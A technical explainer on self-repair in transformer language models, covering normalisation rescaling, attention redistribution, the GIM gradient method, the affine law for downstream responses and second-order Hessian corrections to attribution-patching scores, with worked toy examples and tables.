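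The scale factor usually falls after an ablation because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement rarely restores the length. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping. They therefore advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation at its clean scale.

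Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated its contribution by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. For this rough estimate, they kept few tokens and capped each token's value at 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that the normalisation restores 30% on every token, or everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

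Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for normalisation in models judging whether statements are true. They gave the core neurons for the verdict their values from the opposite statement and studied how later neurons changed their contributions. For one example neuron in each of three models, rescaling could explain at most 0.6% of the change after an ordinary swap, and at most 4.5% after an intervention four times as strong. In half of the cases, rescaling would have pushed the neuron's contribution the wrong way. They also point out that these neurons switched from opposition to support, which multiplying by a positive scale can't cause.

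This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate. Swapping in an opposite value doesn't remove a neuron's output, so it need not shorten the residual stream, and Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't carry over to deletions. The two figures also measure different things. A 2% rescaling changes one neuron's contribution by only 2%, and Ahmad and colleagues compared this change with the neuron's total change. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, the same 2% applies to the entire remaining logit, which is usually far larger than any one component's contribution.

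### Redistribution of attention

Attention heads have their own normalisation. A head computes a score for each position it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the information at those positions. Removing one score raises all the other weights, so the output barely changes if the other positions carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair.

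Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two positions each carry a value of 1, and the third carries 0.

| Scores removed | Resulting weights | Head's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.98 | – |
| First | 0, 0.96, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.96, 0, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

Removing both scores costs about 25 times as much as the two separate losses added together.

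The gradient is small for the same reason. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the slope of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Raising one score takes weight away from the other positions, so only the differences between positions matter, and positions that contribute equally drop out of the sum. If the head's output in the example is also the final output, the slope for the first score is $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$, although the slope for its weight is 1.

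This is not a false negative by the definitions used here, because removing either attention score alone has little effect. Kramár and colleagues' attention fix would also give a small ablation score. The most affected components are earlier ones that help set the attention scores. They often have no direct effect on the next token, so $D - C$ can't measure the compensation.

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in seven language models. They took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output and kept those from heads attending noticeably to at least two positions. They counted a case of self-repair when all these positions had nearly the same slope $g$. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of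 the effects of removing each one alone. This confirms that the mechanism operates in real models, but it doesn't show what share of all self-repair comes from attention, because they selected the cases for meeting the condition in the formula.

### A gradient rule for joint effects

Edin and colleagues use this finding in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the gradient in three ways. First, during the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more equal. At their chosen temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same formula gives 0.042 instead of 0.0098. The flatter weights give more influence to positions with different information, so the terms no longer nearly cancel out.

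The second change treats the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, which keeps the rescaling described above out of the gradient. The third halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full product once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180 in this example. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is too crude for a component that affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

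They tested GIM on the public benchmark that Brunello and colleagues used for IPE. The benchmark builds circuits from the connections with the highest scores and measures how much of the full model's performance they keep. A value above 1 means the circuits perform better on average than the full model, presumably because they leave out connections that make the answer less likely.

| Method | GPT-2, name completion | Qwen-2.5, name completion | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average of 11 settings |
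|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| Plain gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Gradient averaged over several steps | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

GIM did about as well as the averaged gradient on a second measure, which is how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. This measure ignores the signs of the scores, so GIM's advantage on the first measure may come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

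The softmax change seems to contribute least to these gains. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn on a related task, ranking input tokens by importance. They measured how much the model's output shifted after they deleted the highest-ranked tokens, with a larger shift meaning a better ranking. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69, compared with 0.36 without the constant scale factor, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.68 without the softmax change. In other tests, the softmax change sometimes helped more and sometimes hurt. They expect the results to carry over to circuits but did not run this comparison on them.

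Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of single heads poorly. On the five heads with the largest real effects, its error was significantly larger than plain attribution patching's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On name completion in GPT-2, its error was 55% of the range of real effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. The exception was a task in which GPT-2 completes a year with a later one, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%. Even there, it identified fewer of the most important heads than attribution patching did.

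A smaller comparison by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, found the opposite. GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6% for attention heads and from 35% to 31% for neurons. The figures for heads are much lower here, presumably because they describe a typical head rather than the five most important ones, which would explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and Wang mention only the softmax change in describing how they ran GIM, so it isn't clear whether they included the other two.

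Given GIM's purpose, its poor results on single heads are mostly to be expected. Zhang and Wang take the effect of ablating one head as the correct answer, while Edin and colleagues want to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. In the three-position example, a method that splits the joint loss equally would give each of the first two positions 0.49, which is about 25 times too high by Zhang and Wang's standard. Zhang and Wang accept that their results don't invalidate GIM for its intended use.

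The benchmark results in Qwen-2.5 also show that the two aims differ. Patching each connection measures its separate effect exactly, yet it scored 0.85 on multiple choice, while GIM scored 2.47, so more accurate estimates of single effects would not have closed the gap.

Edin and colleagues illustrate their aim with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them separately would suggest that neither is responsible. But this reasoning supports using the joint effect only if the ablation being studied would change both attention scores. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues call this naive, since a change to one early component may affect only some of them, and the number of paths to check grows exponentially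 with depth.

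## When a gradient registers the compensation

A gradient score can include self-repair, because the clean-run gradient contains the slope of every later component's response. The score is accurate if these slopes stay roughly constant between the clean and ablated activations. If a later component responds over only part of that range, the gradient can miss or overestimate the response.

### Three response shapes

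Let $x$ be a component's output, which falls from 1 to 0 under ablation. The component adds $x$ directly to the metric $y$, and later components add a response $R(x)$, so $y = x + R(x)$. The direct effect is 1. The true total effect and the gradient score are

$$C = 1 + R(1) - R(0), \qquad \hat C = 1 + R'(1).$$

The error is the slope of $R$ at the clean run minus its average slope over the step. Three simple responses each give a different result.

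| Later component | Metric | Self-repair | True total effect | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional suppressor | $y = x - 0.7x$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Switching backup | $y = x$ while $x \ge 0.2$, otherwise $y = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold suppressor | $y = x - \max(0,\, x - 0.3)$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The proportional suppressor has the same slope everywhere, so the score exactly equals the total effect. Both are well below the direct effect.

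The switching backup has no effect near the clean run, so the gradient reflects only the direct effect. This produces a false positive, which a single real patch would reveal.

The threshold suppressor removes everything above 0.3, so a small change at $x = 1$ leaves the output unchanged, although full ablation lowers it by 0.3. The gradient score is therefore a false negative, and GradDrop would raise it only to $1/(L-1)$, or about 0.03 in a 36-layer model.

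An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two suppressors because they have the same direct effect, total effect and self-repair. The accuracy of the scores also depends on the size of the step. If a patch moved $x$ only from 1 to 0.5, the backup would not switch on, and all three scores would be correct.

McGrath and colleagues used two toy models to show how a total effect can be zero. In both, $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x = u$ on the clean run. In the erasure model, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero. In the self-repair model, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, so setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ at $u$. The proportional suppressor is a partial version of erasure, and the switching backup is a version of self-repair. Their self-repair model switches exactly at the clean value, where the function jumps and has no gradient. Moving the switch down to 0.2 gives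 the function a gradient at the clean value, but that gradient is misleading because it doesn't include the backup's effect.

McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation in Chinchilla 7B as approximately linear, but this is a relationship across prompts, with one full ablation per measurement. Their self-repair model would also produce a perfect line, because on every prompt the ablation removes $u$ and the backup restores $u$, so the linear relationship doesn't distinguish self-repair from proportional suppressors. For a gradient to register the compensation, the response must be linear along the step on a single prompt, which full ablations can't show.

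Nanda describes a real case that resembles the switching backup. GPT-2 Small's backup heads compensate by shifting their attention, a strongly nonlinear response that cancels the loss under the full patch but not under a partial one. The linear estimate can therefore give a redundant head a large score even if the model compensates perfectly for the full patch. Nanda considers this an advantage because it reveals a head that ablation would miss. The explanation is informal, and Nanda did not measure the response at intermediate activations.

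### Varying the ablation by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues did measure responses at intermediate activations. Their four models judged paired statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, the researchers adjusted the one or two core neurons responsible for the verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint $m$ is 4, and the difference $\Delta$, the partner's activation minus the statement's own, is −4. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to

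$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

which here is $4 + 2\lambda$. They call $\lambda$ the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron keeps its clean value of 6, at 0 it sits at the midpoint, and at −1 it takes the partner's value of 2, as in ordinary activation patching. Doses below −1 overshoot the partner's value. They used eight doses from 1 down to −7.

At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the verdict. They call the procedure a nested intervention, because it patches the later neuron inside a model whose core they have already altered:

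1. Run the statement with the core at dose $\lambda$ and record the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at dose $\lambda$, and store the later neuron's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but give the later neuron the stored activation.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

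A positive result means the later neuron supports the right answer at that dose. The procedure also works for other directions in the weights, such as a single output channel of an attention head.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution $E_r$ of a later direction $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

They call this an affine law, since the line need not pass through zero. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through $r$, and is negative if $r$ opposes the core. The constant $\text{own}_r$ covers the input $r$ gets from other parts of the model, which they fitted separately for true and false statements. For a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, the line on true statements is about $-0.40 - 0.40\lambda$. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.80 on the clean run and by 0.40 at the midpoint,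 and has almost no effect once the core has the partner's value.

### How well the line fits

Of the 81 later directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes and 16 had positive slopes, which means that those 16 reinforced the core. Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

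Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The variance explained by the predictions ranged from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama), and the median error was about 9% of a direction's range. A backup that switches on late would have stayed flat at both doses, so the typical response here is not a late switch.

They ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, using 300 prompt pairs. They changed name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten later heads from the known circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had classed five of the seven as backups, so even these backups responded gradually on average.

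Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that changed direction partway. At the clean run, the slope of its fitted curve was about four times as large as the average slope and had the opposite sign, so a gradient would be a very poor estimate of this response. The curvature came mostly from head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues treated head 10.7 as part of the core and changed it too, head 11.10's response became almost straight.

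Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions continued along the same straight line. Activation patching always ends at a dose of −1, but zero-ablating the example neuron is a dose of −2. The dose from mean ablation is close to zero on average, but when a pair's two activations are nearly equal, even a small shift is a large dose, and some doses reached 5.1 in absolute value. In GPT-2, mean ablation put head 9.9 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%. The evidence for straight responses therefore supports gradient estimates of activation patching better than estimates of zero or mean ablation.

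### What this implies for gradient scores

If a later response is linear over the patched range, the gradient includes all of it. Later components could then remove 70% of a head's direct effect without causing any error in the head's score. Much self-repair is probably of this kind, since Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer's opposition to the previous layer grew almost linearly with that layer's output. This is an inference, because neither study compared its responses with gradient scores.

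Ahmad and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the inference. They report how the whole model's margin changed when they moved the core from its clean value to the partner's, and then when they moved it the same distance further. If the margin's curvature is constant, these two changes give an estimate of its slope at the clean run, and so of the gradient's error.

| Model and statements | Change in margin, first step | Change in margin, second step | Implied error of the gradient score |
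|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true | 2.07 | 2.27 | 5% too small |
| Gemma, true | 2.85 | 2.38 | 8% too large |
| Qwen, true | 5.26 | 5.07 | 2% too large |
| Qwen, false | 4.70 | 7.54 | 30% too small |

None of these errors would hide the core neurons, but the figures come from only 50 pairs per model, and the core neurons have large total effects. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, an error of about 10% in the indirect effect can reduce its score to zero. Responses that are linear enough to score the core neurons may therefore be too nonlinear to score such a component.

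### How far the inference holds

The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task at one token position. Ahmad and colleagues picked the 81 directions before running any doses, so they did not select them for straight responses. However, a backup whose output has no visible link to truth or falsehood would be missing from the set. They acknowledge that some components may have no connection to the core on the clean run and become active only under ablation, and their results do not rule this out.

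The fits are also a weak test of whether the relationship is linear at the clean run, where the gradient is taken. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. In another test, predicting the clean dose from four others gave a median error of 18% of the range, twice the error at the doses in between. Ahmad and colleagues' doses are symmetric around zero, so adding even a large quadratic term would hardly change the average slope, though it would change the slope at the clean run. The small change they point out in the fitted slope, a median of 0.6% to 2.5%, is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is linear there.

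The nested intervention misses some curvature. The statement's core and its partner's core are always the same distance from the midpoint, on opposite sides, so any bend that affects both equally cancels out. For the three toy responses, with a partner whose clean value is $x = 0$, the procedure gives the following contributions for the later component.

| Later component | Contribution at dose 1 | Contribution at dose ½ | Line's prediction at dose ½ | Error as a share of the range |
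|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional suppressor | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0% |
| Switching backup | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 25% |
| Threshold suppressor | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.35 | 7% |

The threshold suppressor deviates from the line by less than a typical direction in the real data did. The results are therefore evidence against switching backups, which cause false positives, but they can't rule out threshold suppressors, which cause false negatives.

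The GPT-2 test avoided this cancellation because it took the later head's replacement activation from the partner's clean run. However, its criterion was loose, since a head could count as linear as long as its quadratic term was no larger than its linear term. The ratio of the quadratic term to the linear term would be 0.43 for the threshold suppressor, and nine of the ten heads had ratios of up to 0.57.

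The lines also describe averages over hundreds of pairs, and averaging can make a nonlinear response look linear. Suppose that on each prompt a backup adds 1 once $x$ falls below some threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On every prompt the gradient score is 1 and the true effect is 0, but the backup's average output is $1 - x$, which is linear. Nothing suggests that real responses are this abrupt, but fits to single prompts would be better evidence than fits to averages.

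The gradient is computed separately for each token, so the large variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found doesn't necessarily make gradient scores inaccurate, even though it might seem to contradict the affine law. If later components restore 20% of the direct effect on one token and 90% on another, both scores can be right.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the variation in ablation studies comes from uncontrolled doses. With resample ablation, a replacement from a similar prompt barely changes the component, while one from an opposite prompt changes it fully. That explains why results differ between replacements, but not why Rushing and Nanda's points lie so far from a line. If the later response were proportional, a larger dose would increase the direct effect and the self-repair together, and the points would stay on the line.

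The scatter must therefore have another source. The strength of the response could differ between tokens, or the final normalisation could restore an amount that hardly depends on the head's direct effect. Neither would necessarily cause a large gradient error. The response could also be curved, which would cause a large error. Rushing and Nanda measured only complete ablations of each head, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

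### Freezing the normalisation

A common change to the backward pass can remove one kind of self-repair from the score. Nanda recommends treating the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant when computing the gradient, and GIM does this too. This doesn't affect the forward pass, so the scale factor still changes in a real ablation.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. As before, let $r$ be the final stream, $\ell$ the correct token's logit, $h$ the head's output and $h'$ its replacement. For a normalisation that only divides by the stream's overall size, the two gradient scores are

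$$\hat C_{\text{free}} = D - \ell\,\frac{r\cdot(h-h')}{|r|^2}, \qquad \hat C_{\text{frozen}} = D.$$

The second term of $\hat C_{\text{free}}$ is the gradient's estimate of how much the normalisation repairs. Freezing the scale factor removes this term, so the score equals the direct effect.

In the earlier example, the logit was 10, the direct effect was 0.5 and the ablation shrank the scale factor by about 2%. The first two rows below use that logit and scale-factor change, and assume the head's output is small compared with the stream. In the last row, a patch replaces the entire final stream with one of the same length but a quite different direction (cosine similarity 0.5), and the logit falls from 10 to 4.

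| Patch | True total effect | Score with free scale | Score with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, direct effect 0.5 | 0.31 | about 0.3 | 0.5 |
| One head, direct effect 0.1 | −0.10 | about −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole final stream | 6 | 1 | 6 |

For a single head, the ordinary gradient handles the normalisation well, and freezing the scale factor makes the score worse and can give it the wrong sign. For the whole stream, freezing gives the right answer because the scale factor doesn't change. The ordinary gradient extrapolates the stream's length linearly from the clean run, which falsely implies that the stream gets much shorter.

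This fits Nanda's finding that gradient estimates were poor for patches of the entire residual stream. Kramár and colleagues also expect freezing to help most for these patches, since the clean and replacement streams usually have similar lengths even when their directions differ. They left testing this to future work.

How much freezing changes the score also depends on the metric. If the researcher measures the correct token's lead over a rival, and that lead is 2 on the clean run, the total effect in the first row is 0.47. The free score is about 0.46 and the frozen score is still 0.50, so freezing makes little difference.

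A researcher who freezes the scale factor and then verifies the top components with ordinary patches is comparing two different quantities. For example, repair by the normalisation could account for the whole gap between a head's frozen score of 0.5 and its measured effect of 0.31, but the researcher may mistake the gap for a failure of the linear approximation. Holding the scale factor at its clean value in the real ablation as well would remove this mismatch. Neither change affects how later heads and neurons respond, so a suppressing head still lowers an earlier head's score.

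## Second-order corrections for the downstream response

A gradient score is wrong when the metric curves between a component's clean activation and its replacement. A researcher who can measure that curvature at the clean run can in principle subtract most of the error. Zhang and Wang propose such a correction, which works well when the metric curves mildly but fails when it bends sharply or bends only far from the clean run.

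### The error term

Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives at the clean run, which describes how fast the gradient changes. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ collects everything of higher order. The contribution is $C = M(a) - M(a')$ and the gradient score is $\hat C = -\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, so

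$$C - \hat C = -\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta - \Phi.$$

If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, then $|\Phi| \le L_3|\delta|^3/6$. Halving the patch would cut the quadratic term to a quarter and this limit to an eighth. For small patches the quadratic term is therefore nearly the whole error, and the corrected score is

$$\hat C_{\text{HVP}} = \hat C - \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

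In the earlier example, a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90. Its metric is $M(x) = x - 0.81x - 0.09x^2$, and ablation moves $x$ from 1 to 0. The slope at the clean run is 0.01, so the gradient score is also 0.01. The second derivative is −0.18, and subtracting half of it (−0.09) from the gradient score gives 0.10, which is exactly the true total effect. The correction can be computed without identifying which paths cancelled, because the Hessian adds up the curvature of all paths just as the gradient adds up their slopes.

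### Computing the correction

A head output with 64 numbers has a Hessian with 4,096 entries, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. This Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes two backward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt and compute the gradient, keeping a record of the computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply the gradient by the fixed vector $\delta$ to get a single number.
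3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is $H\delta$.
4. Multiply by $\delta$ again and halve.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the step into $K$ equal parts and repeat the calculation at the start of each part:

$$\hat C_{K} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

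The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of $K$. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient along the same path but has no second-order term.

Correcting components one at a time takes more compute than patching them, and patching leaves no approximation error. Zhang and colleagues found this on name completion in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons in a layer took 19 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five, but patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds.

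The correction can save compute only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang define it for one component at a time, but in an appendix they describe a single product for all of them, which gives a different quantity. Suppose the metric is $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and ablating either component changes its value from 1 to 0. Ablating $x_1$ alone lowers the metric from 4 to 1, so its effect is 3. The gradient score is 4, and the correction for $x_1$ alone brings it to 3. A single product for both components also includes their interaction, which lowers the corrected score for $x_1$ to 2. This is half of the joint effect of 4, which may be useful, but it isn't the effect of ablating $x_1$ alone.

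Interactions are often much larger than a component's own curvature. For name completion in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio of each head's interactions, combined as the root of their summed squares, to its own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77 among all 1,152. In a large batch, the interactions could easily be far larger than the term the correction is supposed to supply.

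### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the response of the later network, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons in three models, they compared the curvature of the metric with that of the neuron's own activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature as the correction produced errors above 750%.

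The comparison is less informative than it looks. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $f$ its activation function and $n = f(z)$ its output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{dn} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{dn^2}.$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, and the second is the downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang's local quantity, $f''(z)$, omits that slope, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. A large ratio and a weak correlation could therefore appear even if the downstream curvature were zero.

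The activation function seems to cause most of the gradient score's error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, Kramár and colleagues found a median error of 35.2% for patches to neurons' inputs but 4.3% for patches to their outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. As they note, a real patch has the same effect at either place, so a researcher can avoid most of this error by taking the gradient at the output. The correction adds little after that, reducing the error for neuron outputs by only 2% to 7%.

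The argument is sound for attention heads because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its attention weights are applied, so any curvature must come from later in the network. One step reduced the typical head's error by 72% to 90%.

### A warning sign for cancelled scores

The same product gives a measure of how far to trust a gradient score. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the size of the original estimate:

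$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat C|}.$$

The name is a little confusing, since a high value means an unreliable estimate. At 0.1, the correction would change the gradient score by 10%, and at 1, it could double the score or reduce it to zero.

Cancellation raises this value because it shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator. The next table shows the cancelled component from above with different errors in the indirect estimate, assuming the later response is quadratic.

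| Error in the indirect estimate | Gradient score | Size of the correction | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 10% too large | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 11.1% too large | 0.00 | 0.10 | Infinite |
| 20% too large | −0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |

If the indirect effect reinforced the direct one instead, a 10% overestimate would need the same correction of 0.09, but the gradient score would be 1.99 and the reliability score only 0.05. The reliability score is therefore highest for the components that cancellation hides. But it is also high for many components that don't matter, since a gradient score of 0.0001 with a correction of 0.0009 also gives 9. A researcher looking for false negatives should rank components by the corrected score, not the reliability score.

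Zhang and Wang suggest computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that on GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the full gain with 28% of the compute. But the reliability score already includes the correction, so applying a one-step correction to every component takes no extra compute. The threshold can save compute only on further work, such as extra steps or real patches.

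As a detector, it catches most bad estimates but raises many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of components, with 89% recall and 36% precision. For every 1,000 components, that means about 144 correct flags, 256 false alarms and 18 missed bad estimates. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by only 10%. Zhang and Wang don't explain the difference, so the threshold probably needs to be reset for each use.

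The detector does better on components with larger true effects. When Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, the area under its detection curve was above 0.97 in every model they tested, compared with 0.70 for the full Pythia-410M sample. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Head L4H11

The earlier false negative from the name-completion task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, shows both the warning that the correction can give and its limits.

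| Measure | Size of effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Gradient score | 0.174 | 27 |
| After a one-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The correction adds 0.230 to a gradient score of 0.174, which gives a reliability score of 1.32, far above the 0.3 threshold. The correction closes only 39% of the gap to the true effect, so most of the error came from higher-order terms. Still, the head ranks 12th, so anyone who patches the top twenty will verify it.

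Overlap with the true top twenty heads rose from 95% to 100%, a gain of one head. Overlap with the true top ten rose from 80% to 90%. L4H11 still ranks 12th, so it can't account for this gain. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation with real patching hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567.

It isn't clear that cancellation caused this false negative. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, a kind that Wang and colleagues describe as marking a repeated name at its second occurrence. Such a head has no direct effect on the next token, so any cancellation would have to be between indirect paths, and Zhang and Wang did not measure those. (The label itself may be unreliable. They also call head 9.9 a negative name mover and 10.7 a name mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.)

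### Gains and a failure

The next table gives the average errors for the five most important heads, again as a share of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Gradient score | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
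| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction helps a great deal on name completion in most models, but very little on factual completion. On the later-year task, five steps also raised the ranking's overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%.

In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang had expected problems in this model because the patches are large, which makes the curvature at the clean run unreliable for approximating the rest of the step. Five steps reduced the error to 18.03%, only slightly below its original value.

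Using more steps did not reduce the remaining error of integrated gradients, which was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. If the metric is smooth, summing its slopes over finer and finer steps must converge on the effect of the real patch. Either the metric's slope changes too sharply for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates and the real patches measured slightly different interventions. The same question arises for the factual tasks, where five correction steps and ten steps of integrated gradients both left an error of about 41% in Gemma-2-2B.

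### Where the bend lies

Four simple responses show when the correction should work. The first is the cancelled component from above. The next two are attention weights in a head that chooses between two positions, where the patch lowers one position's score relative to the other's. The last is the threshold suppressor, which removes everything a component adds above 0.3.

| Response | Gradient score | One step | Five steps | True effect |
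|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild bend, strong cancellation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention, score advantage falls from 2 to −8 | 1.05 | 5.05 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Attention, score advantage falls from 10 to 0 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Threshold suppressor | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the bend is close to the clean run. One step extrapolates this strong curvature all the way and overshoots badly, as it may have done in Pythia-410M. In the third row, the head is saturated. Its reliability score of 5 is a clear warning, but one step still recovers less than 1% of the effect.

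The reliability score gives no usable warning about the threshold suppressor. The suppressor's slope and second derivative are both zero at the clean run, so one step corrects nothing and the reliability score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose gradient score is exactly zero. But if the component also had a small effect of 0.01 along a separate linear path, its gradient score would be 0.01, its reliability score would be 0, and the estimate would look fully reliable.

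Extra steps help only once one of them starts below the threshold. The estimate is still zero with two or three steps, then 0.25 with four and 0.20 with five. The guarantee about the square of $K$ doesn't apply because it assumes a smooth metric, and this one has a corner.

A switching backup makes the detector err in the opposite direction. The backup has zero curvature at the clean run, so the detector gives the resulting false positive a perfect reliability score.

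### The correction compared with GradDrop

The correction and GradDrop fail in different cases. The correction recovers the full 0.10 for the cancelled component in the table, while GradDrop in a 36-layer model gives about 0.04. For the threshold suppressor, the correction gives 0 and GradDrop gives about 0.03. GradDrop can help even when the metric looks flat at the clean run, because it depends on the size of the direct effect and not on curvature.

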